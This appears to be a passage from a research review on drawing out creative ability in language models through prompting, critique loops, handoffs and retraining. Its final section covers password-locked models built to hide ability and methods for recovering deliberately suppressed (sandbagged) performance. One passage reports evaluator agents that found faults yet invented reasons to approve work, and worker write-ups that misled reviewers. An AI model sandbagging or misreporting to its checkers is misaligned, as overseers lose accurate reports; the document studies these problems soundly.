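The clearest gains are in variety. Asking a model for several answers, each with a probability, makes its stories and poems more varied, and human raters confirm this. The same prompt's effect on the quality of a single piece ranges from a small loss to a small gain, depending on the model and the version of the prompt.

Some methods improve both variety and quality, but mainly for sets of answers. On CREATE, iterating and resampling produce more connections that are true, specific and new. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with training data. They had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each prompting method, then trained small models on the questions and worked solutions. The small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics benchmarks before this training, 30.6% after training on questions from direct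 requests, and 37.5% after training on questions from the best version of the new prompt. The more varied set was also more useful for training, which could be measured because the benchmark questions have right answers.

A trained helper model can increase variety much further. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write short guidance for each request, which a second, unchanged model then followed. They rewarded guidance that led to new, varied and good answers. They trained the helper using only a small Qwen model's answers, but its guidance also worked on four commercial models. It increased the number of distinct answers by a factor of 4.5 to 10, but quality rose by only 0.5% to 4.6%. The commercial models could already write all of these answers, but the helper's training provided some of the judgement about which direction to take.

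A user who wants one good story benefits from variety only if someone can choose well. Suppose a model picks its favourite of five drafts, and its judgement correlates with true quality at 0.3. By the best-of-n formula, choosing raises expected quality by about 0.35 standard deviations. A prompt that doubles the spread in quality among the drafts raises that gain to about 0.7 of the original standard deviation, but if it also lowers average quality by more than the 0.35 it adds, the user is worse off. A skilled editor would gain more from the wider spread, so the same prompt could then be worth using.

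The critique experiment is the best evidence here that prompting improves individual stories, but it relies on GPT-4o's scores. A stronger test would give readers a one-draft story, the best of several drafts and a revised story, all produced by the same model with equal computing power, without telling them which is which.

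## Experiments with prompts and critique loops in open-ended design

Developers and researchers have run similar experiments on web pages and product ideas. An unchanged model can produce a better design for three reasons. The model may do more work, by trying more versions or thinking longer about each. An outside critic may find faults the model missed. Or a person may have written their own taste into the prompt, for example by listing fonts they like.

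If a design improves when the model does more work on it, or when another copy of the model critiques it, the model was capable of more than its first attempt showed. But a page that looks better because a person chose the fonts mainly shows that the model can follow instructions. Most published attempts mix these sources of improvement.

### Purple gradients and banned fonts

Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills*, from November 2025, reports that when someone asks a language model for a landing page without further guidance, the page almost always has the Inter font, a purple gradient on a white background and very little animation. The article attributes this to the model sampling the most likely design choices, which are inoffensive ones because those dominate the web pages in the training data. This is a visual form of mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling*, however, attributes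 mode collapse partly to the people who rate answers.

The remedy is a set of instructions about 400 tokens long, stored as a "skill", a document the model loads when a task calls for it. The instructions warn the model that its designs tend to look generic, give advice on typography, colour, motion and backgrounds, and list things to avoid, including the Inter font and purple gradients. A separate typography prompt recommends specific fonts, such as Playfair Display for an editorial look, and tells the model to pair very light font weights with very heavy ones.

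These are a designer's decisions, so most of the improvement they bring comes from a person's taste. The model appears to have contributed something too, because asking only for more interesting fonts seemed to improve other parts of the page. A font instruction doesn't specify a layout or a colour scheme, so any improvement there must have come from the model.

The evidence consists of pictures of a landing page, a blog and a dashboard, each with and without the skill. The article gives no ratings, nor the number of attempts made for each picture. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product, and the article promotes the skills feature.

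When told to avoid the usual fonts, the model often settled on Space Grotesk, which the typography prompt recommends. The general prompt now warns against that font as well. A later product, Claude Design, also relies on a list of clichés. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* quotes the list, which adds the font Fraunces and rounded boxes with a coloured left border. As such a list grows, more of the taste comes from whoever maintains it, and the model still hasn't shown that it can recognise a tired choice for itself.

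Other instructions leave more of the decisions to the model. Anthropic's *Frontend Design* describes a plugin that has the model decide on the purpose, the audience and a visual direction before it writes any code. Another skill gives the model different tools. Claude normally built each small application in the chat product as a single file, because the product could display only single files. The skill added scripts for building a larger project and packing the result into one file. With these scripts, Claude built a whiteboard application that let users draw various shapes and add text, whereas the earlier version had been very basic. The model already knew how to build the richer version, but the default setup discouraged it from doing so.

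### A separate evaluator

Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes a more elaborate procedure at Anthropic. A harness is another name for a scaffold. This one began with the observation that models confidently praise their own designs even when a person would find them mediocre. Rajasekaran therefore had one agent build a web page and another grade it on four criteria:

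- **Design quality:** whether colours, lettering, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- **Originality:** whether the page shows deliberate choices or relies on templates and familiar AI patterns.
- **Craft:** whether spacing, contrast and similar details are technically sound.
- **Functionality:** whether users can understand the page and complete tasks without guessing.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, but its work was often bland on the other two criteria, so they received more weight. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, explored it, took screenshots, scored it and wrote a detailed critique. The builder then refined the design or abandoned it for a different style. Each run had 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours.

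In one run, the task was to build a website for a Dutch art museum. By the ninth round, the builder had a polished dark landing page, much as Rajasekaran expected. In the tenth, it replaced the page with an idea of its own, a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

The critic's feedback may not have caused this leap. If each fresh attempt had a 10% chance of producing an idea this unusual, ten attempts without criticism would produce at least one about 65% of the time. Rajasekaran had not seen such a leap from a single attempt, but the article doesn't compare the loop with ten independent attempts.

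The evaluator's scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The article doesn't include the scores, and the only other judgements of the pages' quality are Rajasekaran's own.

Part of the gain clearly came from the wording of the criteria. The builder had them in its prompt, and its first-round pages were noticeably better than the default before any feedback from the evaluator. The phrase "museum quality" also pushed the designs towards one look. The later feedback reflected some of Rajasekaran's taste too, because the evaluator's prompt included examples that Rajasekaran had scored. The loop is therefore good evidence that the criteria, scored examples and feedback work in combination, but weak evidence of how much the model could have done without them.

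The same method gave clearer results on software, where some faults are obvious. Claude Opus 4.5 was given a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. Working alone, it built a program whose games did not respond to the controls. With a planner and an evaluator, it built one that made playable games. The second run cost more than 20 times as much, and the comparison includes only one run of each setup.

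The planner is better evidence of low effort than the evaluator, which needed more help from a person. The planner was a Claude model instructed to be ambitious, and it turned the sentence into a specification with 16 features. Without it, the builder started coding immediately and made a program that did less. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults, then generated their own reasons to approve the work anyway, whereas in Greenblatt's projects the worker's write-up could mislead the reviewer. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's records and rewrote its prompt wherever its judgement differed from a person's.

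With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was no longer worth its cost on tasks the model handled reliably alone, though it still helped on harder ones. In a later test, the agents built a program for composing music. The evaluator was less useful on musical taste because Claude cannot hear, a limitation that a stricter prompt would not fix.

### Learning what an unknown judge likes

Fulcrum Research's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* introduces a task in which an agent has to discover the criteria it must satisfy, whereas Anthropic's builder could read its criteria. The agent writes a prompt for a second model, which writes poems on set topics. A judge model scores the poems against a hidden rubric based on the style of a particular poet, such as Milton. The agent uses the scores to revise its prompt repeatedly, but it can get only a fixed number of them. Its final prompt is then tested on new topics.

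Judges differ in how strictly they score, so the researchers put the results on a common scale:

normalized score = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

S is the judge's average score for poems written from the agent's prompt, S₀ is the average with no guidance, and S₁ is the average when the poem writer can see the rubric. If S₀ is 3, S₁ is 8 and S is 5, the normalized score is 0.4.

Fulcrum Research found that agents improved with more labels but by default did not use all the labels available. With larger budgets, agents used more labels but a smaller share of them. Claude Fable 5 did best with small budgets, but it gained nothing from the largest budget, and its performance levelled off near that of Opus 4.6.

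In June 2026 the researchers published experiments on whether agents could do better without changing the models. Opus 4.6 was both the agent and the judge, the smaller Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems, and there were five hidden rubrics. In one addition to the agent's prompt, the researchers told the agent that the task was learnable, that some prompt would score around 9 on the judge's scale, and that 4 was far from the best possible score. In another, they advised it to look for very different hypotheses, compare good and bad examples, and run controlled tests.

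The researchers also tried four changes to the scaffold, here with a budget of 10,000 labels and both additions to the prompt:

| Change to the scaffold | Result |
|---|---|
| After each submission, tell the agent to work harder | The agent eventually insisted that it had finished and stopped using labels |
| Withhold the final test until the agent has used 95% of its labels | The agent wasted labels by retesting old prompts in very large batches |
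| After each submission, hand the work to a fresh agent with a summary and all the results | Among the highest scores |
| Shorten the agent's working history every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

Handoffs and the two prompt additions together roughly doubled the score at every budget. The researchers distinguish two sources of improvement, using more of the budget and gaining more per label, but don't give the percentage due to each. The separate experiments give a fair idea of the split.

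With a budget of 10,000 labels, the additions to the prompt raised the score even though agents stopped after fewer labels, so that gain came entirely from using labels better. Handoffs then kept the runs going much longer, and using more of the budget also helped. With a budget of 1,000 labels, agents already used nearly all of them, which left little to gain from using more. Splitting that budget among five successive agents, with 200 labels each, still improved the results. These runs used about 2.4 times as many tokens as runs with the prompt alone, so much of the apparent improvement in label use came from thinking more about what each label meant.

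The comparison avoids some of the problems with Anthropic's loop. The default agents had the same judge and budget, so access to a critic can't explain the difference. The additions to the prompt don't mention poetry, so they didn't tell the agents what makes a poem good. The gain from handoffs is one of the clearest cases of underelicitation in this area.

The gain from the prompt needs more caution because the sentence about learnability gave the agent a fact it had no way of knowing. That fact alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 with 1,000 labels. A long instruction to try hard had no positive effect. In 13 of the 15 runs where the scaffold kept telling the agent to work harder, the agent said it could find no further improvement, with more than half its labels left on average. The agents seem to have stopped partly because they mistook a plateau for the best possible result.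 Someone who wants an original logo usually can't give a model a similar hint, because they can't say what score the best logo would get.

A high score also shows that the agent learned the rubric, which doesn't mean the poems were good. Opus 4.6 may have found the rubrics easier to guess because the judge was the same model, though GPT-5.5 improved too. The researchers have some stake in scaffolds being useful, since one of Fulcrum's founders, who posts as zef, works on infrastructure for agents.

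### Product ideas, with people as the baseline

Researchers can have potential customers rate product ideas, which have no hidden rubric. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared ideas from business students and GPT-4 for products that would appeal to college students and cost no more than $50. The students had proposed 200 ideas in 2021. GPT-4 produced 100 ideas from the same prompt and another 100 from a prompt that included six successful ideas from earlier classes. About 20 college-age people rated each idea on whether they would buy the product, and a separate panel rated the idea's novelty. The researchers measured diversity as one minus the average similarity in meaning between ideas.

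| Source | Purchase intent | Novelty | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.4% | 40.6% | 0.773 |
| GPT-4, same prompt | 46.4% | 36.7% | 0.585 |
| GPT-4, with six good examples | 49.3% | 36.1% | 0.572 |

GPT-4 also produced 35 of the 40 ideas with the highest purchase intent. Its writing style wasn't the reason, because ratings hardly changed when it rewrote the students' ideas in its own style. The model's first attempts were already good, at least compared with those of students rather than professional designers, but the ideas were too similar to one another.

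The six examples were a mild way of conveying taste in the prompt. They appeared to raise purchase intent by about three points, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they made the ideas slightly more alike. *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that examples also reduced variety in engineering design, while making a model's solutions more like people's. Experts in that study rated the model's solutions as more feasible and useful than crowdsourced ones, but less novel.

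Terwiesch and colleagues then tried to make GPT-4o's ideas more varied. Having the model revise short drafts to differ more from one another before writing them up worked well, as did giving it random personas or design constraints, such as requiring that the product fold flat into an envelope. Adding a Shakespeare sonnet helped much less. Telling the model to make finished ideas bolder worked less well than the researchers expected. Asking for one idea in each of many separate sessions sharply reduced diversity, although pooling separate attempts had worked well on the CREATE benchmark.

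Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) suggest in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that separate sessions of a model all start from the same place, whereas people start from different experiences. They also suggest that earlier ideas constrain later ones within a session, for both people and models. To test this, they had 99 people and 99 sessions of GPT-4o each propose ten fitness products. They sorted the ideas by field, psychological need and product form, which allows 810 combinations, and counted how many combinations each group covered.

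People covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o covered 89. When each session used the persona of a different well-known fitness innovator, the model covered 164. With randomly chosen ordinary personas, such as an award-winning ink chemist, it covered 208, the same as the people. The random personas contained no advice about fitness products, yet they did better than the innovators, who were chosen for their creativity. They seem to work rather like the meaningless random strings that helped Nagarajan and colleagues' models commit to different plans.

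Personas made each session slightly more repetitive, so Deng and colleagues added a revision step. The model listed short titles, made them bolder and more distinct, and then wrote full ideas. In groups of 83, GPT-4o covered 85 combinations by default, 152 with revision, and 240 with revision and ordinary personas. People covered 196 without revision and 184 with a similar procedure, so revision did not help them. The model could evidently produce far more varied ideas than it did by default, without a critic or human judgment.

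The size of the gain is less certain, because the model wrote all ten ideas at once in the revising sessions but one at a time in the default sessions. When the researchers removed this difference, revision added less variety to the personas. They also measured only the variety of the ideas, not their quality.

The problem persists in newer models. Deng and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-5.6 Sol and found the same ranking of methods, but the first ideas from the default sessions were even more alike. Across ten sessions, they covered about 4 of the 28 categories, compared with 9 for GPT-4o and 14 for people.

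More variety isn't always better. In Terwiesch and colleagues' data, the further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy it. Students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas above the median on both purchase intent and novelty. Some of the students' lead in variety therefore came from unusual products that few people would buy, although a company looking for one exceptional idea might accept many failures to find it.

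Generating more ideas also helps. As the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, they covered more of the range of possible products, until their coverage nearly matched that of people's ideas, though some areas that students had explored remained hard to reach. One of the most successful methods for increasing diversity had the model propose new solutions to problems that students had already identified. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that prompting can widen a model's search only among ideas that existing knowledge makes accessible, and can't replace lived experience of an unsolved problem. If so, the model may miss some products, however long it searches, because it lacks information about the need for them.

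## Experiments and comparisons that change the model's training

When researchers retrain a model, it is again unclear whether an improvement comes from an ability the model already had or one it learned during the retraining. The amount and content of the training data are both clues. A model that writes better stories after practising a word game can't have learned much about plot from the game. If a model imitates a novelist after training on all her books, however, it may have learned the style from them.

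### Working backwards from finished texts

Since published stories rarely show how their writers planned them, Wang and colleagues construct a record of the planning afterwards. Their method, Reverse-Engineered Reasoning, takes a request x and a good finished text y, and searches for the reasoning z that makes the text easiest for a language model to predict:

z* = the z with the lowest PPL(y | x, z)

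PPL is perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises the model. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The search works as follows:

1. A language model writes a rough first version of the reasoning, based on the request.
2. The program selects one segment, and the model writes several more detailed replacements. The model can see the finished text, but its instructions discourage copying from it.
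3. The program tries each replacement and calculates the perplexity of the finished text. It keeps the version with the lowest perplexity, which may be the original.
4. The program moves on to other segments until the perplexity reaches a target or it runs out of rounds.

This requires no reward model and no human scores for the reasoning. The finished texts included stories from a Reddit forum, where upvotes served as a rough sign of quality, and out-of-copyright books, for which GPT-4o invented plausible requests. The search produced 20,000 traces for 16,000 requests. Wang and colleagues combined them with about 17,000 traces on mathematics, code and science, then trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on the full set. On the literature and arts part of WritingBench, the trained model scored 70.6, GPT-4o 77.9 and Claude 3.5 59.4. Claude 3.7 judged the texts, and no people rated them.

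Wang and colleagues also trained versions without parts of the data.

| Training data | Literature and arts (WritingBench) | Text continuation (HelloBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 70.6 | 87.5 |
| Without examples from literature and everyday life | 69.8 | 85.3 |
| With the first version of the reasoning, before the search | 65.7 | 84.5 |
| Without phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" | 62.0 | 82.8 |
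| Only mathematics, code and science | 57.7 | 73.7 |

Removing the literary examples lowered the literature score by less than one point. The remaining examples, on subjects such as academic and practical writing, can't have taught the model much about fiction, so most of its literary ability must have come from the base model. This is good evidence of elicitation. Wang and colleagues also found that a Llama base model of similar size struggled to learn the same way of reasoning, so the result seems to depend on what the base model has already learned.

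Adding the writing examples with unrefined reasoning to the traces from mathematics, code and science gained about eight points in literature, and the search gained another five. No version trained on the finished texts alone, so the eight points could come from the texts as much as from the reasoning. There is also no comparison with Qwen's own assistant version of the model. In the *R²-Write* experiments, that version averaged about 72 on WritingBench before any extra training, the same as Wang and colleagues' model, although a different judge scored it.

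The eight-point drop without "Hmm" and "Wait" is hard to explain because Wang and colleagues removed these phrases from the instructions for the search, which probably changed the traces in other ways too. In academic writing, the same change led to a drop of only half a point.

Low perplexity is also an imperfect sign of good planning. A reasoning trace that reveals a story's ending makes that ending easy to predict, even if the trace contains no reason for choosing it. The model could see the finished text when it wrote each trace, so it never had to find a good premise among bad ones.

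### Predicting a novel's next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, had earlier used predictability as a reward for reinforcement learning. They collected 30 novels published in 2024 or later, so that their models were unlikely to have seen them. At each point in a novel, a reasoning model received a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the earlier chapters, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasoned and then wrote a detailed plan for that next chapter. A second copy of the model, which was kept fixed during training, wrote the chapter from the plan.

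During training, the program compared how well the second copy could predict the real next chapter with and without the plan:

improvement = [1 − PPL(with plan) / PPL(without plan)] × 100

If the plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5%. The reward was 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for one between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 for one between 1% and 2%, and 1 for anything higher. At first, the plans of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model were slightly unhelpful, with an average improvement of −0.06%.

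The model trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 of the novels. Gurung and Lapata then had people who worked in creative writing compare chapters written for four other novels. They estimated the following overall preferences from the answers:

| Comparison | Estimated preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Untrained planning over no planning | 66.7% |
| Trained planning over no planning | 76.5% |
| Trained planning over untrained planning | 64.7% |
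| Direct training on the chapters over no training | 15.0% |

Each comparison used only 20 pairs of chapters, with one judgement per pair. If readers had no preference, a given option would win at least 13 of 20 comparisons about 13% of the time, and at least 15 of 20 about 2% of the time. The evidence that trained planning beats no planning is therefore fairly convincing, but the extra benefit of training the planner is uncertain. The advantage over no planning was largest for creativity, at 81%, while plot and character showed almost no difference. The chapters were about equally long, so readers weren't just choosing the longer one.

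Elicitation is a more likely explanation than new learning for most of the gain from planning. Training did not change the model that wrote the chapters, so that model could already write a better chapter when it had a suitable plan. Training may have taught the planner something, but the reward had only four possible values and so carried at most two bits of information per attempt. This can add up over thousands of attempts, but it is a slow way to learn another writer's craft. The planner also never imitated the published prose, and its training data included none of the test novels.

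Training the model directly on the chapters made it overfit and repeat itself. Good examples of fiction therefore aren't enough to make a model write well, at least with a small model and about a thousand long chapters. The trained system's writing also remained far from good fiction. In Gurung and Lapata's early trials, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to a generated one. The reward may limit the method, since it favours plans that lead to the novelist's actual chapter and gives no credit for equally good alternatives.

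The gains were smaller with a three-billion-parameter model, and readers preferred the untrained planner for creativity and language. This kind of training may bring out ability only in models that already have enough of it.

### Practising association with a word game

Another approach is to train on a task that requires some invention but whose result a program can check. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used the game Codenames. One player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue that connects them, such as "platform" for chair, altar and stage. A partner who doesn't know the targets has to pick them out.

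The researchers trained three Qwen3 models both to give clues and to guess, using 3,680 examples. When a model gave a clue, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the partner. The reward was:

reward = share of targets found − share of non-targets chosen − share of guesses not on the board

If a board has four targets and four other words, and the partner picks three targets and one other word, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A good clue has to be broad enough to cover several targets but narrow enough to exclude the other words.

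After training, the eight-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, but the gains were small. An LLM judge's score for its 1,000-word stories rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100, and the judge's creativity score for its five-sentence stories rose from 2.67 to 2.86. The training contained no stories, so it can't have taught the model much about writing them. A real gain would therefore suggest elicitation, but a change of 0.6 points could easily be noise.

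Deshpande and colleagues also can't attribute the gains to association, because they had no comparison model trained by the same method on a different task. The trained model wrote responses about 36% longer, and the extra reasoning might have helped by itself. It didn't help on a puzzle that asks players to sort 16 words into four groups. When the model reasoned first, it did worse after training than before, often because it put the same word in two groups. With reasoning turned off, it solved the same share of puzzles before and after training.

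The effect on variety depended on model size. Each model produced 100 lists of ten words that were supposed to be as different as possible.

| Model | Distinct words among 1,000, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 201 | 101 |
| 4 billion parameters | 158 | 106 |
| 8 billion parameters | 259 | 283 |

On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the smallest model went from 13 correct answers to 17, while the largest fell from 24 to 20. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that the training made the small models more precise and the large one more varied. This is a hypothesis, since each size had only one training run and there were so few problems. Rewarding a model for making associations evidently doesn't guarantee more varied output.

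### Fine-tuning on a single author's books

The largest change in readers' judgements comes from a study that trained models on much more text, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes compete with language models. Each task was to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The writers and models received the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the passage's content.

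In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from these instructions for 50 authors. For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages, and had GPT-4o describe each one's content. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work to turn the descriptions back into the passages. They kept the test passage out of the training data.

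The 28 writers also served as expert readers, though never of their own work, and 516 college-educated people served as general readers. Both groups chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The results are given as odds ratios, with values above 1 meaning that readers favoured the AI text. Odds ratios can make a preference look stronger than it is, so the table also gives the corresponding chance of choosing the AI text.

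| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a majority of the expert readers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs with prompted models, but the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs with fine-tuned models.

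General readers had liked the prompted models' writing from the start. In their explanations, they tended to praise text that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose own writing is known for long sentences. The experts paid more attention to voice, imagery and what a passage left unexplained. The amount of quality that prompting fails to elicit therefore depends on whose standard of quality the comparison uses.

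Much of the reversal may reflect learning rather than an elicitation gap. The fine-tuning data contained, on average, 583 times as many tokens as the prompts. It included thousands of one author's choices about rhythm, syntax and detail, which the model needed to imitate. Twenty excerpts can't contain all of those choices, and the researchers' example of a good imitation depends on choices that are hard to put into instructions.

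Several findings, however, favor elicitation. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no relationship between the amount of an author's text and the improvement, although one author had published two books and another supplied 22. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, clichés explained about 16% of the link between a passage sounding like AI and expert readers preferring the alternative, but afterwards they explained almost none. The training may have worked partly by removing habits that the model acquired in earlier post-training, which would count as elicitation. GPT-4o's original training data may also have included work by some of these authors.

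The lack of a relationship with corpus size is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison is between different authors, some of whom may be easier to imitate, so it doesn't show what would happen if one author's model trained on less text. Even the smallest training set was substantial. The cheapest model cost $25, including $3 for generation, and at $25 per million tokens the remaining $22 implies nearly 900,000 tokens of training. A better test would train copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 passages by the same author, and another copy on good prose by a different author. If ten passages, or the different author's prose, produced most of the gain in quality, elicitation would be the better explanation.

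The researchers also helped the fine-tuned models by regenerating outputs that omitted required content and having GPT-4o correct errors and awkward phrasing. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which readers compared with three human ones, so the result is based on 30 AI passages. The two conditions differed in their models and authors as well as their training, so the difference in reader preference between them doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

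All the participants received a detailed account of what should happen in the passage, so the experiment tested how well a model can write a scene that someone else has planned. It showed that the prose could be much better, but it didn't test whether the models could find a better premise or structure a whole story.

### What post-training adds and what it removes

If fine-tuning works partly by removing habits, it matters where those habits came from, and comparing a base model with its post-trained versions can help show this. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) made this comparison on tasks that reward unpredictability. "Aligned" here means post-trained.

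Aligned models chose 7 too often when picking a random number. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses, they became almost fully predictable in some situations. The base models did better. In poetry, the aligned models' poems were more pleasant but less original than the base models' poems. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the variety of Tulu 3's poems fell at each stage of post-training.

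*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. The researchers studied the OLMo and Pythia families of models, whose training data is public. They could therefore check which phrases in a story or poem had appeared in that data. Their novelty score combines originality o, the share of phrases not in the training data, with a quality score q:

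novelty = 2 × o × q / (o + q)

Novelty here is the harmonic mean of originality and quality, which is low if either is low. Random words would score poorly despite being highly original, as would an exact copy of a famous poem despite its quality. By this measure, post-training reliably increased novelty, mainly because it improved quality.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a base model's poems score 0.8 for originality and 0.3 for quality, while the post-trained model's score 0.6 and 0.7. The base model's poems are more original, but their novelty score is 0.44, compared with 0.65 for the post-trained model's. Base models often lose coherence or ignore part of the request, so many of their unusual poems aren't very good.

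One study's novelty score compares each text with the training data, whereas the other's test of randomness compares a model's answers with one another. A model that wrote the same unprecedented poem a hundred times could get a high novelty score and still show no variety. Post-training can therefore improve a typical poem while reducing the number of different poems a user is likely to see.

Prompting and unusual examples affected novelty much less than post-training did, and they often raised originality but lowered quality. Post-training has probably made it easier to get one good poem by bringing out ability that was hard to reach in the base model. But it may also have made some of the best poems too rare to find when choosing from a hundred.

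### Does reinforcement learning narrow or extend a model's abilities?

Researchers disagree about a similar question in mathematics and programming, where it is easy to measure the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then solved more.

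A simple example shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, while the trained model has an 80% chance on the first and can no longer solve the second. With one attempt at each, the trained model solves 40% of the problems on average and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts at each, the trained model still solves only half of them, while the base model solves about 99% on average.

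Yue and colleagues conclude that this training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. If so, the training is largely elicitation, but it also makes some rarer solutions disappear.

*ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, disputes that this is a general limit. The paper reports that a small reasoning model, trained for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles, could solve some problems that the starting model failed however many times it tried. The gains tended to be larger on tasks where the starting model was weak than on tasks it already did well. Long training on unfamiliar tasks may therefore teach new methods, even if shorter training on familiar mathematics mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

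With enough attempts, a base model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, which inflates its coverage. A model that fails every attempt may still be able to solve the problem, but with a very low chance of success. If the chance is one in 10,000, all 1,000 attempts will fail about 90% of the time. Whether an ability looks new or just very rare therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researchers sample.

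When a model loses coverage, a solution may only have become hard to reach, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with first words. The effect of training can also differ between models. In the Codenames results, the same reinforcement learning halved the smallest model's vocabulary but slightly expanded the largest one's.

Stories have no equivalent measure, because no program can count how many of a hundred drafts succeed. A rough substitute would be the share of requests for which a skilled editor finds at least one publishable draft. This share could rise or fall if post-training improves the average draft but makes drafts more alike.

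The trade-off suggests that the best model for conceptual work, such as developing a theory or a research plan, might be an intermediate checkpoint, a version saved partway through training. It might have had enough post-training to follow an argument and respond to the request, but not enough to settle on the same few ideas. This is untested but plausible, since Tulu's poems were about twice as varied after it was trained to imitate good answers as after preference training. However, a model that writes more varied poems won't necessarily produce sound new ideas, and an intermediate checkpoint may also be worse at following a long argument or noticing its own mistakes.

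Researchers could test this on open model families such as Tulu and OLMo, which have published versions from different stages of training. Specialists would judge ideas from each version without knowing which version produced them, comparing both single answers and the best answer from a large batch. A version with more varied output might do worse on single answers but produce a better best answer.

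## How to measure ability when quality is hard to judge

Researchers can more easily tell whether a method reveals an ability or adds one when they already know what the model can do. To set up such a case, they can hide an ability in a model and then test which methods bring it back.

### Recovering an ability that researchers hid

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do good work only when the prompt contained a password. One was a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters that could write programs. It gave its best answers when it saw the password and otherwise imitated the poor answers of a model with one billion parameters. The researchers then tried to restore its full ability without using the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure its score with the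 password. The other main tasks were solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions and explaining what was wrong with a piece of code.

Training on a few good examples was usually enough to recover the hidden ability, and on tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter gives a model much less information than a full solution. The training also helped on problems the examples didn't cover. Examples from one branch of mathematics restored ability in the others, usually even when each branch had its own password.

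Weak examples limited how much of the models' hidden ability the researchers could recover. When the examples came from a weaker Llama model, the locked models became better than Llama but often stayed far below their hidden level, no matter how many examples they received. On the code explanations, even good examples left a large gap. Fiction has plenty of excellent examples to train on, but if a model could produce better research ideas than any example its evaluators can find, this kind of training might not reveal that ability.

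Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which gave the model no example answers and told it only whether each of its own answers was correct. One version ran for 50 rounds, and in each round the model wrote 640 answers and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code explanations, provided that the locked model's poor answers were sometimes right. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution, so training had little to reward and recovered less.

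Newer methods change the model's internals. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) recovered a substantial part of deliberately suppressed performance by switching off a small share of a model's components, with little effect on its normal performance.

### Why a habit may differ from a lock

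A password-locked model has two complete ways of answering and a simple rule for choosing between them. The researchers had also just trained it to do the task well, so good answers were easy to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden by accident may be less prominent and may depend on the context in more complicated ways. A model that uses its first premise may be able to spot a cliché and write a better opening but have no established routine that combines the two, in which case a few examples can't prompt it to use one.

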